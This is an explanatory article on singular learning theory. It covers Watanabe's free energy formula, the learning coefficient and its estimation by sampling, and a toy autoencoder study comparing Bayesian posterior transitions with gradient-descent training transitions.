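# Singular learning theory's tradeoff between accuracy and complexity, and which solutions neural networks learn

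## The free energy formula and its two predictions

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among the solutions available to a model such as a neural network. The learner starts with some weight on every possible setting of the model's parameters and shifts that weight as data arrive. Statisticians can use classical results to predict where the weight ends up if every setting makes the model behave differently. In a neural network, countless settings produce the same behavior, so the classical results fail, and singular learning theory provides results to replace them.

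The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built the theory. He introduced its central quantity, the learning coefficient, in 2001, set out the full theory in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and published a way to estimate the free energy by sampling in 2013. For most of that time, its users were statisticians comparing Bayesian models. Murfet, Wei and colleagues then made the case for it to deep learning researchers in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020).

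The free energy formula, the theory's main result, describes a tradeoff between a solution's accuracy and its complexity. People often confuse its two predictions. The first is that as data accumulate, a Bayesian learner's belief moves towards more accurate solutions, even when they are more complex. The second is that among solutions of exactly equal accuracy, belief moves towards the simpler one. The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learners, but engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. It is an empirical question whether networks trained that way follow the formula, and whether the algorithms that are simple in the theory's geometric sense are the ones that generalise.

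### Parameters, loss and belief

A neural network computes a function that depends on a list w of d adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output. Squared error is a special case, up to constants. A learner can compute the empirical loss L_n(w), which is the average loss over the n training examples, but not the population loss L(w), which is the average over the whole distribution the examples came from.

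Before any data arrive, the learner holds a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters. After n examples it holds the posterior, whose density at w is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n L_n(w)).

Because of the exponential, small differences in loss produce large differences in density. If one parameter setting has an empirical loss 0.01 lower than another, then after 1,000 examples its density is higher by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But the belief that a learner places in a *solution* is roughly the density summed over the whole region of parameters that implement it, so a slightly worse solution can receive more belief than a better one if its region is much larger.

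How much parameter space a solution occupies depends on whether the model is regular or singular. In a regular model, each parameter setting gives a different function, and any small change to the parameters measurably changes the predictions. (Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predicted probabilities respond to such changes, is positive definite.) A singular model breaks one of these conditions. Many parameter settings give the same function, and the posterior does not approach the bell shape that classical approximations assume.

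The smallest network that shows the problem, f(x) = w₂w₁x, has one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. If the true rule is y = x plus noise, every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 is optimal, and those pairs form a curve. If the output is pure noise around zero, the optimal pairs are those with w₁w₂ = 0, which form two straight lines that cross at the origin, a point called a singularity.

Realistic networks have many such freedoms. In a network of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative input and pass positive input through), doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. Murfet and colleagues show that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights, so the regularity assumption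 of the classical theory fails at all of them.

### Complexity as a rate of shrinking

Take a solution w\* at a local minimum of the population loss, and ask how much of the parameter space around it is almost as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that of w\* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks according to a law that Watanabe established:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

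The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's global definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution, and LLC refers to this local version. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones among the best solutions. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly and stays relatively large even at a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small tolerance is halved, provided m = 1.

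Three small cases show how it works. All logarithms here are natural.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and its excess loss is w². The excess loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). So λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Now suppose the loss is w⁴. The interval within tolerance ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the w² valley is 0.02 wide and the w⁴ valley is 0.2 wide. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the widths are 0.0002 and 0.02. The flatter valley has gone from 10 times as wide to 100 times as wide, and this ratio keeps growing as the tolerance falls. Changing only the ordinary curvature, such as from w² to 3w², changes the width by the same factor at every tolerance.

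The case w₁²w₂² is the tiny network above when its true output is zero. The excess loss stays below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε, which defines a cross-shaped region around the two axes. Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, integration gives this region an area of 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The power of ε is again 1/2, but the area now includes a logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the arms of the cross. Both parameters contribute equally to how fast the region shrinks, and both add extra volume near the crossing point.

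Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, lists rules that shorten many such calculations. If the excess loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs. If it is a product of such terms, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. The product rule gives min(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2 for w₁²w₂² and min(1/2, 1/4) = 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴.

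Near the best setting of a regular model's parameters, a change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of d squares, one per parameter. The sum rule adds 1/2 to λ for each square, which gives the classical values λ = d/2 and m = 1. Every solution in a regular model therefore has the same complexity. In a singular model, λ is less than d/2 at a degenerate optimum if the prior is positive there, and it can differ between solutions. If the loss near a solution is a sum of only d′ squares and is flat in the remaining directions, λ = d′/2. Murfet and colleagues therefore describe 2λ as the effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number.

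### From volume to free energy

The total unnormalised posterior weight in a region W is

Z_n(W) = ∫_W exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and the free energy of the region is F_n(W) = −log Z_n(W). The name comes from statistical physics, where the same integral appears. Lower free energy means more belief.

To see where λ enters, first take out the loss of the solution itself. This leaves a factor exp(−n L_n(w\*)) multiplied by an integral over the excess loss. Next, replace the empirical excess loss by its population value, call it t, and add up the parameters level by level instead of point by point. The amount of volume between levels t and t + dt is dV(t), so the remaining integral is

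∫ exp(−nt) dV(t).

The exponential leaves parameters with t well below 1/n almost untouched and wipes out those with t well above it. The integral therefore comes to roughly V(1/n), the volume of parameters that n examples cannot yet tell apart from the solution. Putting the volume law in and substituting s = nt makes this exact to leading order: the integral is a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

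F_n = n L_n(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for everything that stays bounded as n grows. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the expansion in this form for a model that contains the true distribution.

The sketch skips two hard steps, one of which is deriving the volume law. Watanabe derived it for an arbitrary loss surface from resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The theorem guarantees new coordinates u in which the excess loss becomes a product u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), while the volume element gains a factor u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). Each coordinate then has its own exponent (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest exponent is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it in one patch of the new space. For example, setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the two-parameter bowl w₁² + w₂²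 into u₁²(1 + u₂²) with a volume factor of u₁. So k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the expected d/2.

The derivation also skipped a step when it replaced the empirical loss with the population loss. The two differ by random noise, and the proof has to show that this noise does not change the leading terms. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) write out this part of the calculation in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. In the rescaled variable s, the noise adds a term of the form √s · ξ to the exponent, where ξ behaves like a Gaussian random variable whose size does not grow with n. The noise therefore contributes only to the O(1) term.

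For a regular model, with λ = d/2 and m = 1, the formula reduces to n L_n + (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians still use to choose between models. Schwarz's derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss. For a network with millions of parameters, the criterion penalizes every parameter and would rule out nearly any deep network. Murfet and colleagues call this use of it a mathematical error, since the correct coefficient of log n is λ, which may be far below d/2. The same argument weakens a popular idea about "flat minima", which measures flatness by the curvature of the loss around a solution. In a regular model, curvature affects only the constant c, and so only the O(1) term. In a singular model, some curvatures are zero and the usual curvature formula does not apply.

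Nothing confines the formula to the whole parameter space. Watanabe cuts the prior into pieces, each covering one region k with its own best point w_k and its own coefficient λ_k, and obtains

F_n(k) = n L(w_k) + λ_k log n + O(log log n).

The posterior probability of region k is proportional to exp(−F_n(k)), so most of the probability is in the region with the lowest free energy, and the total free energy is close to that region's. As n grows, a different region can come to have the lowest free energy, and the posterior then jumps from one part of parameter space to another. This jump is a Bayesian transition, which differs from a training transition, where a single network moves from one solution to another during training. Since n is the number of examples, not training steps, training a network for longer on a fixed dataset does not change n.

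The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call extending Watanabe's results beyond that case an open direction. The parameter space must be bounded and closed, with an optimum in its interior where the prior is positive. The log-likelihood must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks do not strictly meet that condition because a ReLU has a corner, though Lau and colleagues note that the standard assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. For the regional version, w\* must be a local minimum of the population loss and at least as degenerate as any equally good point in its region.

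The most restrictive condition is relatively finite variance. It concerns the difference in loss, on each example, between any parameter setting and the best one. The average squared difference must not exceed some fixed multiple of the average difference. The condition holds automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data. One way of violating it matters a great deal for the second prediction.

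### The crossover prediction

In an invented example, a simple solution has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, and a complex one has loss 0.09 and λ = 6. Ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies are 0.10n + 2 log n and 0.09n + 6 log n.

| n | Simple solution | Complex solution | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 52.0 | 71.9 | 470 million to 1 for the simple |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 131.4 | 45 million to 1 for the simple |
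| 3,230 | 339.2 | 339.2 | about even |
| 3,500 | 366.3 | 364.0 | 11 to 1 for the complex |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 955.3 | over 10²⁷ to 1 for the complex |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 4 log n, near n = 3,230. In general, they are equal when n / log n equals the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. Halving the gap in loss to 0.005 would move the crossing to about n = 7,090. The switch is abrupt relative to the sample size. At n = 3,000 the odds still favor the simple solution by nearly 8 to 1, but at n = 3,500 they are 11 to 1 against it.

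The crossover prediction is that as n grows, the posterior moves from simple, less accurate solutions to complex, more accurate ones. This happens because n grows faster than log n, so a fixed difference in population loss eventually outweighs any difference in λ.

When two solutions differ in loss, more data eventually favours the one with the lower loss, even if its learning coefficient is higher. This is the opposite of a common summary of the theory, that more data favours solutions with a low learning coefficient. Dividing the free energy by n gives a complexity penalty of λ (log n)/n per example, which falls from 0.0069λ at a thousand examples to 0.000014λ at a million. The summary is partly right at small n, since in the example the simple solution's lead over the complex one grows until n = 400 (the gap in learning coefficient divided by the gap in loss) and then shrinks. But an asymptotic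 formula is least reliable in that range.

The exact crossing point is also uncertain. The O(1) term contains each region's prior weight and constant c, which can differ widely between regions. If they favoured the simple solution by a factor of 150, the crossing in the example would move from about 3,230 to about 3,800. The crossing also shifts from one dataset to another because the formula contains the empirical loss. The theory fixes only the direction of the switch between solutions and how its timing depends on the two gaps.

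Watanabe adds that the region where the posterior concentrates at a given n need not have the lowest generalisation error. He also lists the jumps as a difficulty for AI alignment, because they make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

### The tie-break prediction and its limit

Now let the two losses be equal. The terms in n cancel, and the log n terms decide. If the solutions have coefficients λ₁ < λ₂ and the same multiplicity, the odds in favour of the first are

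exp(−F_n(1)) / exp(−F_n(2)) ≈ constant × n^(λ₂ − λ₁).

The tie-break prediction is that, among solutions of equal loss, the posterior increasingly favours the one with the lower learning coefficient λ as the data grows. The odds in its favour grow as a power of n, which is slower than the exponential shift at the crossover. For the w² and w⁴ valleys, whose coefficients differ by 1/4, ten thousand examples multiply the odds by 10. For coefficients of 2 and 6, the factor would be n⁴, or a trillion at n = 1,000. If the coefficients are also equal, the posterior increasingly favours the solution with the higher multiplicity, but the odds grow only as a power of log n.

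This only works if "equal loss" is meant strictly. The formula contains the *empirical* loss, and two different functions with the same population loss will hardly ever have the same empirical loss. The differences between their losses on individual examples average to zero over the whole distribution, but in a sample of n examples they add up like the steps of a random walk. So n times the gap in empirical loss has a typical size of s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference on a single example. This grows faster than the log n in the complexity term.

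An invented example shows when this begins to matter. Suppose λ differs by 4 between two solutions and s is 0.5. At n = 100, the difference in complexity contributes 4 log n = 18.4 to the free energy gap, while random fluctuations are about 5, so the simpler solution very probably wins. The two effects are equal near n = 4,500. At a million examples, complexity contributes 55 and the fluctuations are about 500. The winner is then whichever function happened to fit the sample better, so each of the two has a nearly equal chance.

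Nagayasu and Watanabe worked out this case in full. Two different functions with equal population loss violate the condition of relatively finite variance: the average difference between them is zero while the average squared difference is not. The expected free energy then acquires a new term,

E[F_n] = n L − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1),

in which μ is the expected size of the luckiest fluctuation, and λ̂ and m̂ average the regions' own coefficients and multiplicities, weighting each region by its chance of having the lowest empirical loss. Their illustration is a single S-shaped unit that tries to fit a plateau, a curve that rises, stays level and falls again, symmetrically about zero. The unit can match the rise or the fall but not both. The two best settings are mirror images with exactly equal population loss, and they are plainly different functions. The data decide between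 them by accident. In the proof λ breaks the tie only when the empirical losses are themselves equal.

The tie-break is therefore reliable only among parameters that compute the same function on the data distribution. These have the same loss on every possible example, so the gap between them is zero in every sample instead of following a random walk. They can still differ on inputs that the distribution never produces. For example, a network trained only on positive numbers might have one group of parameters that returns x for every input and another that returns x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. No amount of training data can separate the two groups, but λ may differ between them because it depends on the volume of low-loss parameters around each. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, all the best solutions agree on the data, so every tie at the optimum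 is of this kind.

Two solutions can also nearly tie in population loss, and they behave like tied solutions until the number of examples, n, is large enough. If their losses differ by one part in a million and their λ values by 4, the crossover comes at about 72 million examples. Below that, the solution with the lower λ has the advantage, as long as the two functions are also close enough on individual examples to keep s small. When a low-λ solution is preferred over one that seems equally accurate, an experimenter therefore has to ask which of the two predictions explains the result, and at what n the other would take over.

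### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume of a region in a space of a million dimensions directly. The practical method rests on a consequence of the volume law. Suppose one samples parameters around w\* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss), where β is an inverse temperature: a low β lets the samples roam, and a high β holds them near the bottom. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the excess loss of the samples follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives back λ. Hence the estimator

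λ̂ = nβ · (average loss over the samples − loss at w\*).

A solution whose loss hardly rises when one jostles its parameters gets a low estimate.

Watanabe's 2013 result recommends β = 1/log n. At that temperature the average of nL_n over the samples matches the free energy in its leading terms, and the noise from the finite dataset weighs less than it would at β = 1. For 100,000 examples this gives nβ ≈ 8,700. Lau and colleagues added two things to make the method usable on networks. The first is a localisation term, a spring that pulls the samples back towards w\* with strength γ, so that they explore the solution in question and not some better one elsewhere. The second is the sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters by

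Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ · gradient + γ(w\* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where ε is now the step size. The procedure starts at the trained parameters, runs for some thousands of steps, throws away the early ones until the loss stops climbing, and averages the loss over the rest.

Every setting can bias the estimate of λ. Lau and colleagues report that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples never spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate is too high, or the numbers overflow. In their tests, the step size had to fall from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for networks of a hundred million. A strong spring masks the shape of the loss, while a weak one lets the chain move to a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative even though the true λ cannot be. They recommend a spring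 strength γ between 1 and 10 when chains run into problems. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the spring leaves λ itself unchanged for suitable γ.

The choice of nβ involves a similar compromise. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a large nβ keeps the estimate local and less biased, but the samples move little and the estimate is noisy. A small nβ risks sending the chain into a neighbouring solution. Researchers often set nβ by hand. In a set of runs on individual network components, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses nβ = 1.77 throughout, with localisation strengths from 0.012 for a single attention head (one small part of a transformer layer) to 0.1 for the full model. The estimate depends on these settings, so comparing it with one made under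 other settings means little.

Exact values of λ would provide a check, but they are known for few models. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) reported that no computer program for calculating λ existed. Mathematicians calculate it for one model at a time by finding coordinates that turn the loss into a product. Watanabe's review lists results for certain mixture models, matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models and some neural networks, including deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It lists none for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The review does list deep convolutional ReLU networks, whereas Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, wrote that nobody had yet calculated the coefficient for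 any deep nonlinear network.

Progress since then has been on small models. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. The bound depends on how many weights attach to hidden units that the true function does not need. It matches known exact values when the network has one input, but can exceed the true value when there are two or more. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give the first algorithm guaranteed to return the exact local value of λ for any polynomial loss, provided the model has only two parameters.

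They also used their exact values to test the sampler. Their networks reuse the same two parameters at every layer, which makes the origin more degenerate as depth increases. With squaring activations, λ falls from 3/4 at one layer to 3/124, about 0.024, at five. With one fixed setting, SGLD estimated these values as 0.677 and 0.006, which are 9.7% and 75.2% too low, but it ranked the five depths correctly. Furman and Lau found that the same kind of estimator, tuned separately for each range of sizes, tracked the exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Both results suggest using the estimates to compare solutions sampled in the same way, and trusting their order more than their size.

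## A toy autoencoder in which the Bayesian prediction can be checked

The free energy formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, so an experiment is needed to check whether the posterior jumps between solutions at practical sample sizes. The ideal test case is a network small enough for a sampler to explore the whole posterior, with solutions simple enough to work out on paper. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used such a network, with 18 parameters, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They sampled its posterior at many values of n, then trained the same network by SGD to see whether it moved between the same solutions.

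### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which means that it tries to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input has six numbers, or features, and the hidden layer has two. The output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane. The network stores a feature along its arrow and uses the same arrow to read it back. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is known as superposition, and earlier researchers devised this model to study it. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, only one feature is active at a time: each example picks one of the six at random, gives it a value between 0 and 1, and leaves the rest at zero.

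Suppose feature i has the value x. Its own output is ReLU(|W_i|²x + b_i), which should equal x. Any other output j is ReLU(x W_i·W_j + b_j), which should be zero. Because the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, features whose arrows are at least 90 degrees apart do not interfere with each other. But a plane has room for only four such arrows. With five or more, some neighbours are less than 90 degrees apart, and part of one feature's value leaks into another's output. Negative biases suppress these leaks but also lower the correct output, and longer arrows make up for that. Even spacing shares the interference equally, and the tips of evenly spaced arrows of equal length form a regular polygon.

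In the hexagon, the arrows are 60 degrees apart and 1.32 long, and the biases are −0.62. When a feature has the value 1, its own output is 1.13 and each neighbour's output is 0.25 instead of 0. In the pentagon, the arrows are 72 degrees apart and the corresponding outputs are 1.09 and 0.14. The pentagon reproduces its five features more accurately, but always outputs zero for the sixth.

In a variant of the pentagon, the sixth output has a bias of 1/12 and no arrow, so the network outputs 1/12 for that feature whatever the input. This is the feature's average value, since the feature is active one time in six and averages one half when active.

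Chen and colleagues proved that all three are critical points (where the gradient of the population loss is zero) and calculated their learning coefficients exactly.

| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5-gon) | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias (5⁺-gon) | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon (6-gon) | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Most of the pentagon's loss comes from the feature it ignores. That feature contributes 0.0556, which the constant guess reduces by only 0.0069. The hexagon has a lower total loss, even though its error on each of the other five features is about three times the pentagon's.

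The learning coefficient λ can be found here by counting the directions in which the loss rises. The network has twelve weights and six biases, and rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 directions. Near the hexagon, the loss rises quadratically in all 17, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow can point anywhere as long as it is short, and the sixth bias can take any sufficiently negative value. The arrow's two coordinates and the bias are therefore free, so the loss rises quadratically in only 14 directions and λ = 7. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes these three parameters, and each adds 1/2 to λ, for a total of 3/2. The constant guess also adds 3/2, because it requires a bias of exactly 1/12 and an arrow of exactly zero length.

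The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, which it is not at squares. Their right angles put the network exactly where the ReLU switches on, so the loss there has different second derivatives in different directions. For squares in the six-feature network, Chen and colleagues had to rely on sampled estimates of λ.

### Where the crossover falls

If we keep only the two leading terms, the pentagon's free energy is 0.06874n + 7 log n and the hexagon's is 0.04819n + 8.5 log n. They are equal when n / log n = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73, or n ≈ 445.

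Chen and colleagues predict 601 instead. The difference comes entirely from one constant, which they take from the prior. Their prior is a standard Gaussian on every parameter, so its density at a solution is proportional to exp(−½|w|²), and solutions with larger weights start with less belief. The quantity ½|w|² is 6.378 for the hexagon and at least 3.624 for the pentagon. The gap of 2.754 makes the prior density about 16 times lower at the hexagon. The crossing then satisfies

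0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.754,

and the solution is n = 601.

A constant included in the asymptotic formula's O(1) term therefore delays the switch by 35%. At n = 600, the difference in λ contributes 9.6 to the free energy gap and the prior contributes 2.75. The constant's share shrinks very slowly with more data because the λ term grows only as log n. At a million examples, the constant would still be 13% as large as the λ term. It has fairly little effect on where the crossing falls unless that is at a low n, because the loss term grows in proportion to n.

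Other constants may be as large as the prior term. The prediction of 601 leaves out how sharply the loss curves around each solution and how far the pentagon's three free parameters can vary. It also leaves out a factor of √(2π) that the Gaussian integral gives for each direction in which the loss rises quadratically. The hexagon has three more of these directions than the pentagon, which adds 1.5 log 2π = 2.76 in its favour. That alone would almost exactly cancel the prior term and bring the crossing back to about 445, though the curvatures and the range of the pentagon's free parameters would then move it again.

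The scale of the loss is also ambiguous. The paper's probability model is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so n should multiply half the squared error. The losses in the table are the full squared error, and the calculation that gives 601 multiplies them by n without halving. Halving them reduces the gap in loss to 0.0103 and moves the crossing to about 1,317. The paper describes the sampling experiment as using the likelihood with the factor of ½. Either the sampler used the full squared error, or the prediction is off by a factor of two and the neglected constants account for the difference.

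So the formula gives good reason to expect a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at several hundred or perhaps a thousand examples, but it is not accurate enough to predict the number to three significant figures.

### Sampling the posterior

To see where the switch happens, Chen and colleagues used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to take long steps through parameter space. They generated ten datasets at each sample size and ran six chains per dataset from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 parameter settings per dataset. They classified each setting by the number of corners in the outline around the six arrows and the number of positive biases. The share of samples in each class estimates that class's posterior probability.

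The pentagon held the largest share until n was between 600 and 700, and the hexagon held it afterwards. The pentagon with a positive bias never held the largest share. That fits the formula, which gives this pentagon the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss.

Counting corners sorts the samples only crudely, because a setting with six corners may look nothing like a regular hexagon. The researchers therefore mapped the samples in two dimensions, using a distance measure that ignores rotations and the order of the features, and inspected the clusters by hand. The clusters matched the known solutions at n = 500, 700 and 1,000. Below about n = 400 they did not match reliably, because the posterior was spread out and some of its probability was on other solutions, including variants of the square.

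The problem at large n is that the posterior concentrates so tightly around each solution that chains can hardly move from one to another. At n = 4,000, most of the chains started near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left, so the measured shares mostly reflected where the chains had started. The experiment is reliable for n from roughly 400 to somewhere above 1,000, a range that includes the switch from pentagon to hexagon.

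Smaller versions of the network gave further checks. With four features, the square reproduces every input perfectly, and it dominated the posterior at all sample sizes. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon as n grew. A square that outputs a constant for the fifth feature has a lower loss than the plain square, but it never dominated, as the formula predicts.

These results support the crossover prediction in a real posterior. They do not test the tie-break prediction, because the competing solutions all have different losses.

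### What gradient descent does in the same network

For the training experiments, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and ran SGD in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes through the data. They started each run near a high-loss variant of the square, with a little random noise added, because this made the network more likely to pass through several solutions as the loss fell. Fewer than 10 of 30 such runs jumped from one solution to another. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained each for 5,000 passes.

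In both experiments the loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus were at the losses of critical points that the researchers had already catalogued. They had found 18 kinds in the six-feature network. The estimated λ rose at each drop.

The paper lists eight different jumps. Most are between squares, some of whose corners may be "dead", meaning that their bias is so negative that their output is always zero. The pattern is easier to see if we sort the six features into those the network represents with a working arrow, those for which it outputs a nonzero constant, and those for which it outputs zero.

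| Chain of jumps | Features with a working arrow | Features with a constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 → 1 |

In the paper's labels, the number is the number of corners, each plus sign means a positive bias, and each minus sign means a dead corner. In seven of the eight jumps, the network gains one working arrow and loses one constant guess. In the last jump, a network with a pentagon solution gains a constant guess for the feature it had ignored.

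No run jumped from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has the lowest loss of the catalogued solutions and the posterior favours it at n = 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a jump may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. The pentagon's geometry may explain why. While the sixth output is switched off and its arrow is short, small changes to its three parameters don't change the loss on any example. This freedom lowers the pentagon's λ, but it also makes the gradient for those parameters zero in every batch, so SGD doesn't push them towards the hexagon.

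The researchers estimated λ with the SGLD method of Lau and colleagues. When they used one fixed setting throughout training, some of the most degenerate solutions got negative estimates, because the sampling chain moved to a solution with lower loss. They then chose a step size for each group of solutions by hand and discarded the chains that had moved. This gave estimates of 7.7 for the pentagon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the pentagon with a positive bias (8.5) and 9.0 for the hexagon (8.5). The estimates are somewhat high, and they differ for the two solutions with the same exact value, though the difference is within sampling error.

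### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The theory does not require training transitions to have matching Bayesian transitions, but Chen and colleagues propose that they do. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training takes a network from one solution to another, the second solution also overtakes the first in posterior probability at some sample size. Neither has to be the most probable solution overall. The hypothesis does not require every Bayesian transition to have a matching training transition, so the absence of a pentagon-to-hexagon jump in training does not contradict it.

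A jump has a Bayesian counterpart if the free energies of its two solutions cross as n grows. If we ignore the constants, a jump that lowers the loss has a counterpart exactly when it raises λ. Chen and colleagues included the prior constants in their comparison, using exact values of λ where they had them and estimates elsewhere. They found a crossing for six of the eight jumps. For example, the free energies for the jump from a square with one constant guess to the pentagon cross at about n = 380.

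The remaining two transitions are 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻. Both start from solutions that represent only one feature properly. Their predicted crossings occur at such low n that a small change in the estimated λ or in the constants could remove them, so the paper treats both cases as inconclusive.

Suppose a network makes several jumps in a row, and the matching Bayesian transitions occur in the same order as n grows. The hypothesis then also predicts that each jump should lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before (again ignoring constants). The observed chains of jumps fit this prediction. Going from the square with one constant guess to the pentagon lowers the loss by about 0.018 per unit of λ, and adding a constant guess to the pentagon lowers it by about 0.005.

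Still, this is a weak test, because almost any jump to a lower loss would have raised λ and therefore passed. When the 18 catalogued solutions are ordered by falling loss, the estimated λ rises at every step but two, and both exceptions are within the sampling error. A network in which some accurate solutions were also simple would provide a much stronger test. The pattern also has a rival explanation that doesn't rely on a posterior. Earlier analyses of gradient descent in linear networks found that training tends to move through solutions of falling loss and growing complexity.

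The evidence about the posterior comes mostly from calculation. In the six-feature network, sampling clearly confirmed only one switch, from the pentagon to the hexagon, which training never made. For the jumps that training did make, the claim that the posterior also switches relies on the free energy formula, often at sample sizes below 400, where the researchers distrust the comparison with samples.

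The hypothesis also does not require the posterior to favour the new solution at the sample size used in training. With 1,000 training examples, the run moved from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess, which has a lower loss. By the formula, the posterior favours the plain pentagon until n is about 1,600, and at n = 1,000 the odds are still about 30 to 1 in its favour. So even if every training transition has a Bayesian antecedent, one cannot use the posterior at a given n to predict where SGD will end up with n examples.

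### The objection from finite data and high dimension

A network with 18 parameters is a favourable test case for an asymptotic formula. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the formula fails for realistic networks, even when the learning is Bayesian rather than by SGD. He accepts that it is correct for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but argues that real networks may never get near that limit.

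One reason is the number of parameters. The theorem's O(1) term is bounded only as the data grows with the network fixed, and it can be very large in a large network. Vaintrob says that in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

The other reason is that singularities are fragile. The w⁴ valley from the earlier examples has λ = 1/4, but if the true loss is w⁴ + δw², the theorem gives λ = 1/2 for any positive δ, however small. The two terms are equal where the loss is of order δ², so the change shows up once n passes about 1/δ². With δ = 0.01, λ would appear to be close to 1/4 with far fewer than 10,000 examples, and 1/2 with far more. Real networks approximate their targets imperfectly in many small ways, so Vaintrob expects their true limiting λ to be close to that of an ordinary regular model.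 The measured values are much lower. If Vaintrob is right, the measurements reflect something other than the exact singularities in the theorem.

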